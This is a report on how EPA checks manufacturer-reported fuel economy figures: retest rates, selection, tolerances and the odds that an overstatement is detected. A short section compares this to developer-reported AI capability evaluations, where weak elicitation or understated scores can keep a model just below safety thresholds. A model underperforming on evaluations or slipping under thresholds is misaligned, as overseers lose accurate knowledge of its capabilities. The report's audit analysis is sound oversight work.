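# How often EPA retests fuel economy claims, whether that rate deters overstatement, and what follows for checking AI evaluation results

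## How US fuel economy figures are produced and checked

Fuel economy is the distance a vehicle travels on a given amount of fuel, measured in the United States in miles per gallon (mpg). Almost every new car and light truck sold there has a window sticker showing its mpg for city driving, highway driving and the two combined. The sticker bears the initials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle pollution, and people often call these figures the car's "EPA rating". In most cases the manufacturer tests the car in its own laboratory, using a method that EPA prescribes, and sends the result to EPA, which does not test the car itself.

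EPA repeats about 15 percent of these tests at its National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. These repeats are called confirmatory tests. The laboratory also checks new vehicles against exhaust emission standards and tests used ones, usually between one and seven years old, to see how well their pollution controls have lasted, according to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*.

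Manufacturers generally supply the measurements behind the fuel economy figures for cars sold in the US, but EPA must issue a certificate before a model can go on sale. The system is therefore only partly self-certification, in which a maker tests its own product and vouches for the result.

### What the manufacturer tests

Carmakers must test at least one representative vehicle for each combination of loaded weight class, transmission class and basic engine, according to *Which Vehicles Are Tested*, a page on the official fuel economy website that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs for the Department of Energy and EPA. Body shape is not one of these criteria, so two models that look quite different can share a test result if they have the same engine and transmission and fall in the same weight class. Some heavy vehicles, such as cargo vans over 8,500 pounds, are exempt from testing.

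*How Vehicles Are Tested*, on the same website, explains that the test vehicle is usually a pre-production prototype. The detailed rules are in part 600 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Exhaust Emissions of Motor Vehicles*. Within each combination, the manufacturer must pick the version it expects to sell most. The prototype must represent a vehicle that the company intends to build, and its engine and drivetrain may have run no more than 10,000 miles. For some versions, the manufacturer can skip a new test and either reuse the figure from an earlier vehicle that it expects to be equally or less efficient, or calculate one with an EPA-approved formula.

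### How the test works

In the laboratory, the car's drive wheels rest on the rollers of a dynamometer, which works like a treadmill. A driver follows a fixed second-by-second speed schedule on a screen. A hose collects exhaust from the tailpipe, and technicians calculate the fuel burned from the carbon in it, which is more accurate than reading a fuel gauge.

The arithmetic is simplest for a diesel. The Code of Federal Regulations gives it as

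mpg = 2778 / (0.866 × HC + 0.429 × CO + 0.273 × CO2)

where HC, CO and CO2 are the grams of hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide that the car emits per mile. Each multiplier is the share of carbon in that gas by weight, so the bottom of the fraction is grams of carbon per mile, and 2778 is roughly the grams of carbon in a gallon of diesel. An assumed diesel that emits 300 grams of CO2 per mile, and next to nothing of the other two gases, comes out at about 34 mpg. The gasoline formula works on the same principle, with corrections for the properties of the test fuel.

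*Detailed Test Information*, from the same government website, describes the five speed schedules, or test cycles. The city cycle is 11 miles of stop-and-go driving from a cold engine, with 23 stops and an average speed of 21.2 mph. The highway cycle covers 10.3 miles at an average of 48.3 mph, with a warm engine and no stops. The high-speed cycle goes up to 80 mph and includes acceleration more than twice as hard as anything in the city cycle. The air-conditioning cycle covers 3.6 miles at 95°F with the air conditioning on. The cold-temperature cycle repeats the city schedule at 20°F with the heater running. For models before 2008, only the city and highway cycles counted. EPA added the others because people also drive fast, use air conditioning and drive in cold weather.

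A car tested on rollers meets no wind, so the rollers have to supply the resistance it would meet on a road. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview of road-load determination procedures* defines this resistance, called road load, as the sum of the forces from air drag, tyre rolling resistance, driveline losses and other friction. The manufacturer supplies the road-load figures. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) explicitly gave the manufacturer that duty, and the current text, in FindLaw's copy, still calls for representative forces for each vehicle.

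Electric vehicles have no exhaust to sample, so testers measure the electricity they use, and find their range by driving them until the battery can no longer keep up with the test's speed schedule. According to EPA, the laboratory results are then usually multiplied by 0.7 to allow for cold weather, air conditioning and fast driving, so a highway range of 200 miles in the laboratory becomes 140.

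### From test result to window sticker

Suppose a gasoline car's prototype gets 35 mpg on the city cycle and 50 mpg on the highway cycle. The manufacturer sends EPA both results with a description of the prototype. It also states that it followed the test procedures, that the prototype meets the emission standards and that, to the best of its knowledge, the prototype accurately represents its version of the car.

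EPA staff then review the submission. They decide whether the vehicle was acceptable and whether the results are reasonable and representative, comparing the results with those of similar vehicles where they can. EPA may also call the car in for a confirmatory test. If it does not, the manufacturer must in some cases repeat the test at its own facility (a manufacturer confirmatory test), for example when the same configuration has failed an emission standard before.

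Often neither repeat takes place. The manufacturer's data then "shall be accepted" under paragraph 600.008(c)(4) of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the 35 and the 50 become this car's official results without a second measurement.

Even after accepting a manufacturer's results, EPA can demand the test vehicle or further tests if an inspection or other information gives it reason to believe the manufacturer tested improperly. Its enforcement officers may enter the manufacturer's laboratories, watch tests and copy records, which the company must keep for five years after the end of the model year. These powers matter mostly once EPA suspects a problem, and it has little reason to suspect a plausible figure that nobody has measured twice.

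The fuel economy data may not be used on a window sticker or in a fleet average until a certificate of conformity covers the vehicle that produced them. EPA issues this certificate to confirm that the vehicle meets the emission standards.

Next the manufacturer converts its laboratory results into sticker values, which are lower, because laboratory driving is gentler than real driving. It can do this with results from all five cycles. It can also take a shortcut and estimate the values from the city and highway cycles alone, provided that the five-cycle results of the vehicle it tested for the emission certificate do not fall too far below the estimate (more than 4 percent for city driving, or 5 percent for highway driving). The shortcut is easiest to follow in gallons per mile, the inverse of mpg:

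city sticker value = 0.004091 + 1.1601 × city laboratory value

highway sticker value = 0.003191 + 1.2945 × highway laboratory value

The assumed car gets 35 mpg on the laboratory city cycle, or 0.02857 gallons per mile. The city formula converts that to 0.03724 gallons per mile, or 26.9 mpg, and the sticker shows 27. The car's 50 mpg on the highway cycle becomes 34. The manufacturer then averages the two in gallons per mile, weighting city 55 percent and highway 45 percent, to get a combined figure of 30 mpg.

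The manufacturer calculates the fuel economy values on a car's window sticker. It must send them to EPA at least five working days before the model goes on sale, but it normally does not need EPA's approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer's values "shall constitute the EPA fuel economy estimates" unless EPA finds that the company departed from the prescribed calculation. The "EPA rating" is therefore legally EPA's figure, even though EPA may not have measured or calculated it.

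### The fleet average, and why a high figure pays

The same two laboratory results, without the downward adjustment, also feed the fleet average, which is the average fuel economy of all the vehicles a manufacturer produces in a category, such as passenger cars, in a model year. With the results weighted 55 to 45, the assumed car counts as about 40.5 mpg, although its sticker shows 30. The manufacturer must submit test data that represent at least 90 percent of its actual production in each category. EPA's *Data on Cars used for Testing Fuel Economy* describes how other agencies use the figures. The Department of Transportation checks the fleet averages against the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, the federal minimums for each manufacturer's fleet. The Internal Revenue Service uses EPA's data to collect the gas guzzler tax, which manufacturers pay on cars with especially low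 mpg. The Department of Energy publishes the sticker values in an annual Fuel Economy Guide for buyers.

A manufacturer therefore has several reasons to want a high number. Buyers see it on the window sticker, along with the estimated yearly fuel cost and how much more or less they would spend on fuel over five years than with an average new vehicle. A higher number may also keep an inefficient car from incurring the gas guzzler tax, which would otherwise have to appear on the sticker. And a higher result on a model that sells in large numbers raises the fleet average, which can spare the company expensive engineering on its other models. That last motive weakened in 2025, when Congress cut the civil penalty for missing the CAFE standards to zero.

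Small errors in the laboratory results are enough to matter. If the assumed car's results were 5 percent too high, the manufacturer would report 36.75 and 52.5 mpg instead of the true 35 and 50. The sticker would then show 28 city, 36 highway and 31 combined instead of 27, 34 and 30, and the car would count as 42.5 mpg in the fleet average instead of 40.5. A buyer would hardly notice the difference on the road, where weather and driving style affect fuel use about as much.

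A few of the rules guard against overstatement. A manufacturer may lower its sticker values if it thinks they are too high, but it may not raise them at its own discretion. If EPA determines during the model year that the correct values are lower, the company has 15 days from EPA's notice to start putting new stickers on the affected cars it has not yet sold. But someone has to find the error first, and if nobody retests a car, the manufacturer is in the best position to find it.

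### The parallel in artificial intelligence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models work under a similar arrangement. In a developer-reported evaluation, a developer tests what its own model can do, such as break into computer systems, and publishes the result or sends it to a government. Some legal duties and several developers' own safety policies depend on these results, because they set a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability at which the law or policy requires extra safeguards. Few AI tests have anything as strict as the speed schedule that a driver must follow on the rollers. The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. A high score may help to sell the model, but a developer can also have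 a motive to understate its results, unlike a carmaker, because a score just below a capability threshold saves it the cost of the safeguards. The counterpart of EPA's confirmatory test is a replication, in which someone other than the developer repeats the evaluation.

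## What share of vehicles EPA retests and how it chooses them

EPA has stated its retest rate in several ways, each a percentage of something different. On a web page last updated on 1 July 2026, EPA says it confirms "approximately 15% of all test results". EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, a page about window stickers that manufacturers had to correct, puts the agency's independent testing at "about 15% of vehicle models each year". EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, which justifies the paperwork required of carmakers, gives the rate both as 10 to 15 percent of "all the vehicle tests the manufacturers perform" and as 10 to 15 percent of the vehicles that manufacturers test for certification. EPA's *2007 Progress Report Vehicle and Engine Compliance Activities* (2008) put the 2007 rate at 15 percent "of all test groups".

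### Fifteen percent of what

A test is one run of one vehicle over one test cycle. Most vehicles go through several cycles, so tests outnumber vehicles.

A test group is a larger unit that comes from the emission rules, not the fuel economy rules. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1999), which set up a simpler certification system called CAP 2000, defines it as a set of vehicles that must meet the same emission standards and whose engines have the same displacement, number of cylinders, and cylinder arrangement. To certify a test group, the manufacturer normally runs emission tests on only one vehicle, the version it expects to pollute most.

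Fuel economy testing divides vehicles more finely, by weight class and transmission class as well as by engine. A six-cylinder engine that comes with two transmissions, in cars of two weight classes, could form one test group and still need four vehicles tested for fuel economy.

Neither scheme matches what a buyer would call a model. In a General Motors example from EPA's *2008 Progress Report Vehicle and Engine Compliance Activities* (2010), one test group covered both the Chevrolet HHR and the Chevrolet Cobalt, but versions of the HHR were spread over three test groups and versions of the Cobalt over three others. If EPA retests one Cobalt, it has checked one version of that model and perhaps one version of the HHR too, so it is not obvious how many models that counts as.

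A 15 percent retest rate can describe programmes of different sizes, depending on whether the rate is a share of test groups or of vehicles. Suppose carmakers have 100 test groups with four fuel economy vehicles in each, and run every vehicle on the city and highway cycles, for a total of 400 vehicles and 800 tests. If EPA picks 15 test groups and retests one vehicle from each on both cycles, it retests 15 percent of the test groups but under 4 percent of the vehicles and tests. To retest 15 percent of the vehicles, it would have to run 60, four times as many, and those could come from as many as 60 of the test groups.

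Counting retests by vehicle, or by individual result, is most useful for judging whether they discourage overstatement, because a manufacturer reports figures for each vehicle and cares about the chance that EPA will retest that one.

Even a percentage of test results combines different kinds of tests, and EPA may not retest each kind equally often. In 2007 manufacturers had to run the air-conditioning and cold-temperature cycles, but EPA's confirmatory tests covered only the city, highway and high-speed cycles and a test for fuel evaporation. EPA was then far less likely to retest a cold-cycle result than a city-cycle result. The present rule allows EPA to repeat any of the five fuel economy cycles.

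A retest rate based on this year's tests also leaves out every sticker that uses a result from an earlier model year, which EPA calls carryover. A car sold for five model years with the same data may have been considered for a retest only once, when the manufacturer first submitted the result, unless something later prompted EPA to look again.

### What the counts show

For model year 2007, EPA counted 427 test groups of cars and light trucks, and 15 percent of that is 64. A chart in the same report shows 718 confirmatory tests for that model year: 301 on the city cycle, 266 on the highway cycle, 122 on the high-speed cycle and 29 for evaporating fuel. That is about eleven tests for each of the 64 test groups, including nearly five on the city cycle.

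Repeat tests account for some of the five runs per group. A vehicle that fails an emission standard is tested again, and EPA repeats a test when its result disagrees with the manufacturer's. But only 53 of the city tests failed, too few to explain five runs per group. EPA probably tested more than one vehicle in many of the groups it picked. If it tested most of the vehicles in each, then 15 percent of test groups would be about the same as 15 percent of vehicles, and the gap would be smaller than in the assumed industry above.

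In its next report, EPA counted certificates instead of test groups and restated the 2007 figure as 518, explaining that the earlier 427 was the number of test groups. Certificates outnumber test groups because a test group whose vehicles have different systems for containing fuel vapour needs a certificate for each system. Fifteen percent of 518 is 78, whereas 15 percent of 427 is 64.

Later counts come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory Has Taken Steps to Mitigate* (2021), a study of how the coronavirus pandemic affected the Ann Arbor laboratory. Around that time, 36 manufacturers of cars and light trucks held about 600 certificates, according to a slide presentation by Jim Blubaugh, an official in EPA's Office of Transportation and Air Quality.

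| Period | Certificates, cars and light trucks | Vehicles in EPA confirmatory tests | EPA confirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model year 2007 | 518 | – | 718 |
| Model year 2008 | 512 | – | 724 |
| Calendar year 2019 | about 600 | 123 | 394 |
| Calendar year 2020 | – | 42 | 133 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two cover model years, and the last two cover calendar years. The 2019 figures leave out January, when a lapse in government funding stopped the work, and the 2019 and 2020 figures include only valid tests. The earlier totals may include some tests that manufacturers ran, because EPA wrote in 2010 that either it or the manufacturer may test a vehicle that EPA selects.

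Even so, EPA's count of confirmatory tests fell by 46 percent between model years 2008 and 2019, or by about 41 percent after allowing for the missing January, while the number of certificates rose by about a sixth. EPA was therefore repeating a smaller share of manufacturers' tests, unless manufacturers had also cut their own testing by about 40 percent, for example by reusing more old results.

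The official percentage seems plausible given the vehicle counts. If 123 vehicles were 10 to 15 percent of those that manufacturers tested, manufacturers tested between 820 and 1,230 that year. That is believable for companies that held about 600 certificates and needed several fuel economy vehicles for some of them. If each of the 123 came from a different certificate, EPA checked about 20 percent of certificates, so the rate for the same year depends on whether it is measured by vehicle or by certificate.

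EPA's reporting on this has slowed. Its *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* lists five progress reports, from 2008, 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2019, and showed none newer when EPA last updated it in March 2025. The latest report, from April 2019, covers model years 2014 to 2017. Three of the five reports cover model years 2009 to 2017, so the table compares only the two ends of that period.

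EPA also publishes a data file on its test cars for every model year from 1984 to 2025. The fuel economy data in these files come from both EPA's own laboratory and the manufacturers, so the files are the natural starting point for working out the share EPA retested in a given year.

The July 2026 web page lists the 15 percent figure without a vehicle count or a year. EPA gave the same percentage for 2007, when it ran nearly twice as many confirmatory tests as in 2019, so the figure looks more like a rule of thumb or a target than a yearly measurement. The range of 10 to 15 percent is probably safer to quote.

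### The laboratory's capacity

EPA plans confirmatory testing by number of vehicles. According to the Inspector General, the laboratory's target was 150 vehicles in both 2019 and 2020. It reached 146 in 2019, which is higher than the 123 in the table because it includes vehicles whose tests were invalid. With a fixed target, the percentage EPA retests depends on how many vehicles manufacturers test. If manufacturers go from testing 1,000 vehicles a year to 1,500 because the market has more models and versions, the share EPA retests falls from 15 to 10 percent without any decision by EPA to check less.

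In 2019 the laboratory ran 2,267 tests on cars and light trucks, against a target of 2,600. Only 394 of the tests it ran, about one in six, were valid confirmatory tests. The laboratory also tested cars that people already owned, compared its measurements with those of other laboratories, and ran tests to help EPA write new regulations.

EPA does all its confirmatory testing of cars and light trucks at its Ann Arbor laboratory, so this retesting halted when the building closed in March 2020. Testing staff did not return until September, and vehicle testing stopped for seven months. Staff then gave priority to confirmatory tests, and a limited number of manufacturers' vehicles began to arrive in mid-October. By December vehicle testing was at about 60 percent of capacity. The laboratory tested 43 of the 150 vehicles planned for the year, and 42 gave valid results.

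Manufacturers still needed certificates during this time, because EPA kept its emission standards and deadlines in force. The share of results that EPA confirmed must therefore have dropped. If the 123 vehicles it retested in 2019 were 15 percent of those manufacturers tested, and manufacturers tested as many in 2020, EPA's share in 2020 was about 5 percent. Manufacturers probably tested fewer, since their laboratories also closed for a while. The tests that they must run on customers' cars fell by 43 percent that year. If certification testing fell as much, EPA's share was about 9 percent.

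These counts end in 2020, so they don't show whether the laboratory still tests close to 150 vehicles a year with its 2026 staff and budget.

### A second tier of retests

EPA's share is not the whole of the retesting, because manufacturers also have to repeat some of their own tests. The CAP 2000 rule of 1999 made this a regular part of the system. Its purpose was to make certification simpler and cheaper, and EPA estimated that it would save manufacturers about $55 million a year. Under the rule, a manufacturer had to run a manufacturer confirmatory test at its own facility if its original result met any of five conditions:

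- the same version of the vehicle had failed an emission standard before
- its emissions were high (close to the limit, in effect)
- its fuel economy was higher than expected
- its fuel economy was close to a threshold for the gas guzzler tax
- its fuel economy was high enough to make it a possible leader in its class

If EPA decided to test the vehicle itself, the manufacturer did not have to repeat the test. The result of either kind of confirmatory test became official.

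The last three conditions select results where a manufacturer would gain most from overstating or where an error is most likely. A car just short of a tax threshold needs only a small gain to cross it, and that gain is worth money on every car sold. A manufacturer can advertise that its car leads its class. Even if everybody is honest, surprising or class-leading results are worth repeating because every test has some random error. The highest result among many similar cars is more likely than a typical one to be high partly by luck, so a second run tends to come out lower.

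There is no published count of vehicles that met one of the five conditions, so the combined share of retested vehicles is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of vehicles met a condition and EPA tested 15 percent of all vehicles. If EPA chose only vehicles that met a condition, the combined share would be 20 percent. If EPA ignored the conditions when choosing, the combined share would be 32 percent (EPA's 15 percent, plus a fifth of the remaining 85 percent).

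A manufacturer's own retest is a weaker check than EPA's. Repeating a test in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and road-load figures, can reveal a one-off error but will probably reproduce a systematic one.

### The shorter list in the current rule

The current text is in section 600.008 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator* (the Administrator is the head of EPA). As of 13 August 2026, it listed only two conditions for a manufacturer confirmatory test, both about emissions.

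| Condition for a manufacturer confirmatory test | 1999 rule | Rule on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier failure of an emission standard | Yes | Yes |
| High emissions | Yes | Yes, above a percentage of the standard that EPA sets |
| Fuel economy higher than expected | Yes | Not for the city and highway cycles; EPA may ask for a repeat of the other three |
| Fuel economy close to a gas guzzler tax threshold | Yes | No |
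| Possible class leader in fuel economy | Yes | No |

This matters because the fleet average is based on the city and highway results, and sticker values can be too. Under the current list, a manufacturer whose new car does surprisingly well on these two cycles, and whose emissions are low, does not automatically have to repeat them. The car is measured again only if EPA tests it in Ann Arbor or asks questions about it. A high result on the high-speed, air-conditioning or cold-temperature cycle can still lead to a repeat, but only if EPA requests one.

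EPA can still call in any test vehicle, including one with a suspicious figure, and it may still use its old criteria informally to choose vehicles. But retesting a surprising result on the city or highway cycle now takes one of EPA's 150 or so test slots, whereas under the 1999 rule the retest would have been done in the manufacturer's own laboratory.

It is less clear when the list became shorter. The Code's history note for the section lists amendments in 2010, 2011, April 2024 and on 18 February 2026. The February 2026 amendment may have removed the three fuel economy conditions, but the note does not describe what any of the amendments changed. The list still ends with a semicolon after its second entry, which suggests that later entries were deleted. The section still requires fuel economy tests for its remaining purposes and specifies what manufacturers must do when a repeat differs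 from the original by 3 percent or more.

### Why EPA announces its choice late

The order of events has stayed the same since 1999. The manufacturer tests its vehicle and submits the result. EPA waits until it has the result to tell the company whether EPA will run a confirmatory test. The company may run its own confirmatory test, if it has to, only after hearing from EPA.

When a manufacturer enters a certification result in a database, EPA staff get a notice, review the result, and decide whether to test the vehicle. The agency says it runs tests to verify the manufacturer's results and to make sure that its own laboratory and the manufacturer's produce matching measurements.

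The 1999 rule sets out this order without giving a reason, but the order has clear advantages. A manufacturer that knew in advance which vehicles EPA would test could take great care with those and overstate the figures for the rest without any risk from a confirmatory test. Submitting first commits the company to a number while EPA can still call any vehicle to Ann Arbor.

Late selection also lets EPA choose on the basis of the result. Nobody can pick out a figure that is higher than expected before there is a figure. And because the original result is already in EPA's hands when a manufacturer confirmatory test begins, the company cannot run two tests and submit the one it prefers as though it were the only one. (It could still run unofficial tests before the first submission, and the order of events does nothing about that.)

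A manufacturer may have a new model ready to sell while its prototype waits for a place at the laboratory. To address this delay, the 1999 rule let EPA issue a conditional certificate before it finished its confirmatory test, if the manufacturer attested that the vehicle would pass and EPA had reason to believe it. If the vehicle then failed, the manufacturer had to stop production at once, and it had to agree beforehand to recall the affected cars and fix them at its own expense.

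The rule was more lenient about window stickers. Manufacturers could calculate and use their own sticker values while they waited for EPA's test. If the recalculated value was at least 0.5 mpg lower, the manufacturer had to use it on cars it produced from then on. This requirement didn't cover cars that had already left the factory with the higher value, so a company that overstated a figure could still gain something from the weeks before the retest.

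### Random and targeted picks

EPA picks some vehicles to retest at random and targets others because something about the vehicle or its result attracts attention. Its progress reports for 2007 and 2008 describe this method, as does the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Blubaugh's slides also label confirmatory testing "Random and Targeted". None of these documents gives the share of vehicles chosen each way.

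Only some of EPA's criteria for choosing vehicles to retest are public. The five conditions of 1999 are the most specific guide to what EPA has considered suspicious in a fuel economy figure. EPA also uses information from consumer groups, the car industry and the government's fuel economy website to find models that need further testing. When the pandemic cut its capacity, it ranked test groups by how likely they were to cause excess emissions, and also considered sales volume and weaknesses in the technology. For diesel and small gasoline engines in 2020, it gave priority to new technology and large market share. Most of these criteria are about pollution, but a very clean car can still have an inflated mpg figure.

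When EPA targets vehicles by market share, small segments of the market get less scrutiny. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the standard tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. EPA told its Inspector General that it missed this partly because diesels made up a very small fraction of cars and light trucks and did not merit extraordinary oversight. In model year 2008, manufacturers produced 18,011 diesel cars and light trucks for the US market, about 0.13 percent of the total. More confirmatory tests alone would not have exposed the software, because the cars passed the standard cycles, but EPA's explanation shows that market share influenced where it looked.

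In the same 2018 report, the Inspector General recommended that EPA carry out a formal risk assessment for its programme on cars and light trucks and make better use of other data, such as remote sensing of exhaust on the road. EPA agreed to all seven of the report's recommendations and had completed six by May 2021.

EPA may choose at random which result to check in a confirmatory test, but the vehicle it tests in Ann Arbor is a pre-production one that the manufacturer provides. For cars already on the road, EPA first picks a type of car, for reasons such as past emission problems or new technology, and then usually tests three randomly selected cars of that type, borrowed from owners. In 2007 it tested 142 cars of 47 types this way, most of them two or three years old.

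EPA's transportation office also told the Inspector General that it deliberately varies its oversight methods, such as audits of manufacturers' facilities, partly "to keep manufacturers guessing". EPA had no regular schedule of audits for cars and light trucks and had planned none for 2020. According to Blubaugh, between 2014 and 2017 EPA made 91 field inspections across all the industries it regulates and found faulty measurement software, missing records and test fuel that did not meet the specification. The 15 percent does not include these visits, which can uncover problems that affect every result a laboratory produces.

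There are few enough manufacturers for EPA to test vehicles from most of them every year. If it had spread the 123 vehicles it tested in 2019 evenly over 36 manufacturers, it would have tested three or four from each. The actual spread was surely uneven, since a large manufacturer has many more test groups than a small one. A large manufacturer can be almost certain that EPA will test some of its vehicles in a normal year, but it cannot know which ones.

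The missing split between random and targeted picks greatly affects an individual vehicle's chance of being retested. Suppose, hypothetically, that manufacturers test 1,000 vehicles, EPA retests 150, and 200 of the 1,000 attract attention for some reason. If EPA chose entirely at random, every vehicle would have a 15 percent chance of a retest. If it used 100 retests on the 200 conspicuous vehicles and drew the other 50 at random from the remaining 800, a conspicuous vehicle would have a 50 percent chance and an ordinary one about 6 percent. If it used 140 on the conspicuous vehicles, an ordinary one's chance would be just over 1 percent. In each case EPA could correctly report that it retests 15 percent of vehicles. A manufacturer that kept its overstatement small enough to look ordinary would only have to worry about the random retests.

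## What happens in a retest and what it can reveal

When EPA selects a car for a confirmatory test, the manufacturer normally delivers the test vehicle to Ann Arbor. EPA may instead run the test at the manufacturer's facility, on equipment that EPA specifies. EPA treats each cycle separately, so if it repeats only the city cycle, it accepts the manufacturer's highway figure without remeasuring it.

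Paragraph 600.008(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the steps:

1. EPA runs the test once and compares its result with the manufacturer's, or with the manufacturer's average if the company ran several tests.
2. If the two figures agree, EPA stops, and its own result becomes the official one.
3. If they disagree, EPA runs the test again and compares the new result with the manufacturer's figure and with its own earlier result.
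4. If the new result agrees with the manufacturer's figure, EPA's result becomes official. If it agrees with EPA's earlier result, the average of the two EPA results becomes official.
5. If it agrees with neither, EPA keeps testing, up to four tests in all. If the fourth test still brings no agreement, EPA rejects the vehicle and tells the manufacturer so in writing.

EPA decides whether two results agree. The regulation sets no percentage for EPA's own tests and leaves the matter to "the Administrator's judgment".

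### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer reports 40.0 mpg on the city cycle. Assume that EPA treats a gap of 3 percent or more as a disagreement, which is the threshold the regulation sets for manufacturers' own repeat tests. The table shows four possible retest outcomes.

| EPA's results, in order (mpg) | Comparison | Official value |
|---|---|---|
| 39.4 | Agrees with the manufacturer's 40.0 | 39.4 |
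| 38.5, 38.6 | Both disagree with 40.0 but agree with each other | 38.55 |
| 38.5, 39.8 | The 39.8 agrees with 40.0 but not with 38.5 | 39.8 |
| 38.5, 37.0, 35.8, 34.5 | No two agree, and none agrees with 40.0 | None, because EPA rejects the vehicle |

The 38.55 is a harmonic mean, which averages gallons per mile instead of miles per gallon. It hardly differs from an ordinary average when the two figures are as close as 38.5 and 38.6, but the gap grows as they move apart. The harmonic mean of 30 and 50 mpg is 37.5, while the ordinary average is 40, because the car burns more of its fuel on the miles it drives at 30 mpg.

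The steps don't settle which value to use when EPA's second result agrees with both the manufacturer's figure and EPA's first result, as it would if EPA measured 38.5 and then 39.2. Under one clause of the regulation, EPA would use its test value, and under another it would use the average of its two tests, 38.85. A later paragraph lets EPA choose a single result or an average, whichever it finds most reasonable and representative.

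In the second row of the table, the city value on the window sticker drops from 30 to 29 mpg. By then the car may already be on sale with the manufacturer's value on its sticker, so that value is in effect provisional until the retest. The drop before rounding is nearly 1 mpg, and the 1999 rule required a new sticker on later cars once the drop reached 0.5 mpg. Had EPA measured 39.4 mpg, the drop would have been 0.4 mpg, and the old sticker could have stayed.

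EPA can still suspend a conditional certificate under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*. That power gives it strong leverage over a car that pollutes too much, but little over a clean car with an inflated mpg figure.

### Correction without detection

EPA's result replaces the manufacturer's figure even when EPA finds nothing wrong with it. In the first row of the table, the official figure changes from 40.0 to 39.4. The replacement can also raise the figure, as a measurement of 40.6 would have done here.

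A retest therefore removes an overstatement from the car that EPA tests, whether or not anyone notices it. If the true figure is 39.2 and the company reports 40.0, EPA will on average measure about 39.2, and its measurement becomes the official figure. The company loses what it gained on that car. It can lose more only if EPA concludes that something is wrong and investigates, for example by testing the company's other cars.

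EPA's figure is also a measurement, with random error. An honest manufacturer can lose half a mile per gallon to an unlucky run in Ann Arbor, and because the two figures still agree closely enough, EPA has no reason to run the test again. However, the laboratory holds an international accreditation for testing laboratories, and its quality programme audited about 30 percent of all its tests in fiscal year 2017, according to the 2018 report of the EPA Office of Inspector General.

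### The 3 percent tolerance

A manufacturer must test again if its own confirmatory test on the city or highway cycle differs from the original test by 3 percent or more in either direction. The manufacturer can ask EPA to approve a smaller percentage, which then applies to all its confirmatory tests.

Suppose the original result is 40.0 mpg and the confirmatory test gives 38.6, which is 3.5 percent lower. The manufacturer can accept the 38.6 and stop, or it can run another test. If the new result is 39.5, it is within 3 percent of both earlier results and testing ends. If it is 37.2, it is more than 3 percent from both, and the manufacturer must either test once more or accept the lowest of the three. A manufacturer can always choose to stop early, but only by accepting the lowest result so far.

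Retests need a tolerance because no two runs give exactly the same result. The driver follows the speed schedule slightly differently each time, and instruments drift. Without a tolerance, every retest would end in a dispute. But the tolerance also lets a company overstate its figures by 1 or 2 percent and look the same as an honest company whose original test happened to come out high.

### How large an overstatement one comparison can detect

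The detection probability, q, is the chance that a retest, if EPA runs one, exposes a false result. It depends on the size of the overstatement, the tolerance and the random variation between the two laboratories.

Assume that when a manufacturer reports an accurate figure, the difference between its result and EPA's is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of the differences then fall within 1.5 percent either way. An overstatement of x percent moves the whole distribution up by x. If EPA flags a result when the manufacturer's figure is at least 3 percent above its own, the chance of a flag is

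q = 1 − Φ((3 − x) / 1.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For an overstatement of 2 percent, the distance to the tolerance is 1 percentage point, or 0.67 standard deviations, and about 25 percent of the distribution lies beyond that.

The 1.5 percent standard deviation is assumed, not measured, so the table also gives results for 1 percent and 2 percent.

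| True overstatement | q if the standard deviation is 1% | q if it is 1.5% | q if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | under 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 16% |
| 2% | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| 3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 84% | 75% | 69% |
| 5% | 98% | 91% | 84% |

The general pattern does not depend much on the assumption. One comparison usually misses a 2 percent overstatement and usually catches a 4 percent one. An overstatement exactly equal to the tolerance has an even chance of being caught, whatever the variation.

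The regulation is only weak evidence of the true variation. Its 3 percent trigger makes most sense if honest repeat tests rarely differ by that much, which fits a standard deviation of 1.5 percent or less. But the trigger applies to repeats in the manufacturer's own laboratory, where results should vary less than they do between two laboratories.

False alarms do little harm at this stage, since a flag only leads to another test. If the two laboratories' errors are independent and about equally large, an accurate figure will fail two EPA tests in a row well under 1 percent of the time.

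The figures in the table are for a single cycle. If a company overstated both its city and highway results by 2 percent, and EPA repeated both cycles, the chance of at least one flag would be about 44 percent, assuming the two differences varied independently.

A company can also gain from luck without falsifying anything. The regulation requires averaging the tests that a manufacturer reports, but the manufacturer could run three unofficial tests and submit only the best. Under the same assumptions, that would inflate the figure by about 0.9 percent on average, and EPA would flag it less than one time in ten.

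### When a manufacturer's results are high across the board

Retesting several cars can reveal an overstatement too small to stand out in one. Suppose EPA retests four of a company's cars, and each reported figure is 2 percent too high. The average difference has a standard deviation of 0.75 percent (1.5 percent for one car, divided by the square root of four), so a 2 percent average is nearly three standard deviations from zero. An honest company's average would be that high less than once in 200 times.

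Averaging more cars only works if the differences are random. Part of the 1.5 percent may be a constant offset, caused for example by rollers that run slightly differently in the two laboratories, and averaging doesn't remove that. EPA would then see that the company's results were generally higher than its own, without knowing which laboratory was wrong or why.

Under the regulation, EPA may reject all the fuel economy data a manufacturer has submitted if EPA finds "an unacceptable level of correlation" between its own data and the manufacturer's. The rejection lasts until the cause of the discrepancy is found and the manufacturer shows that its data are valid.

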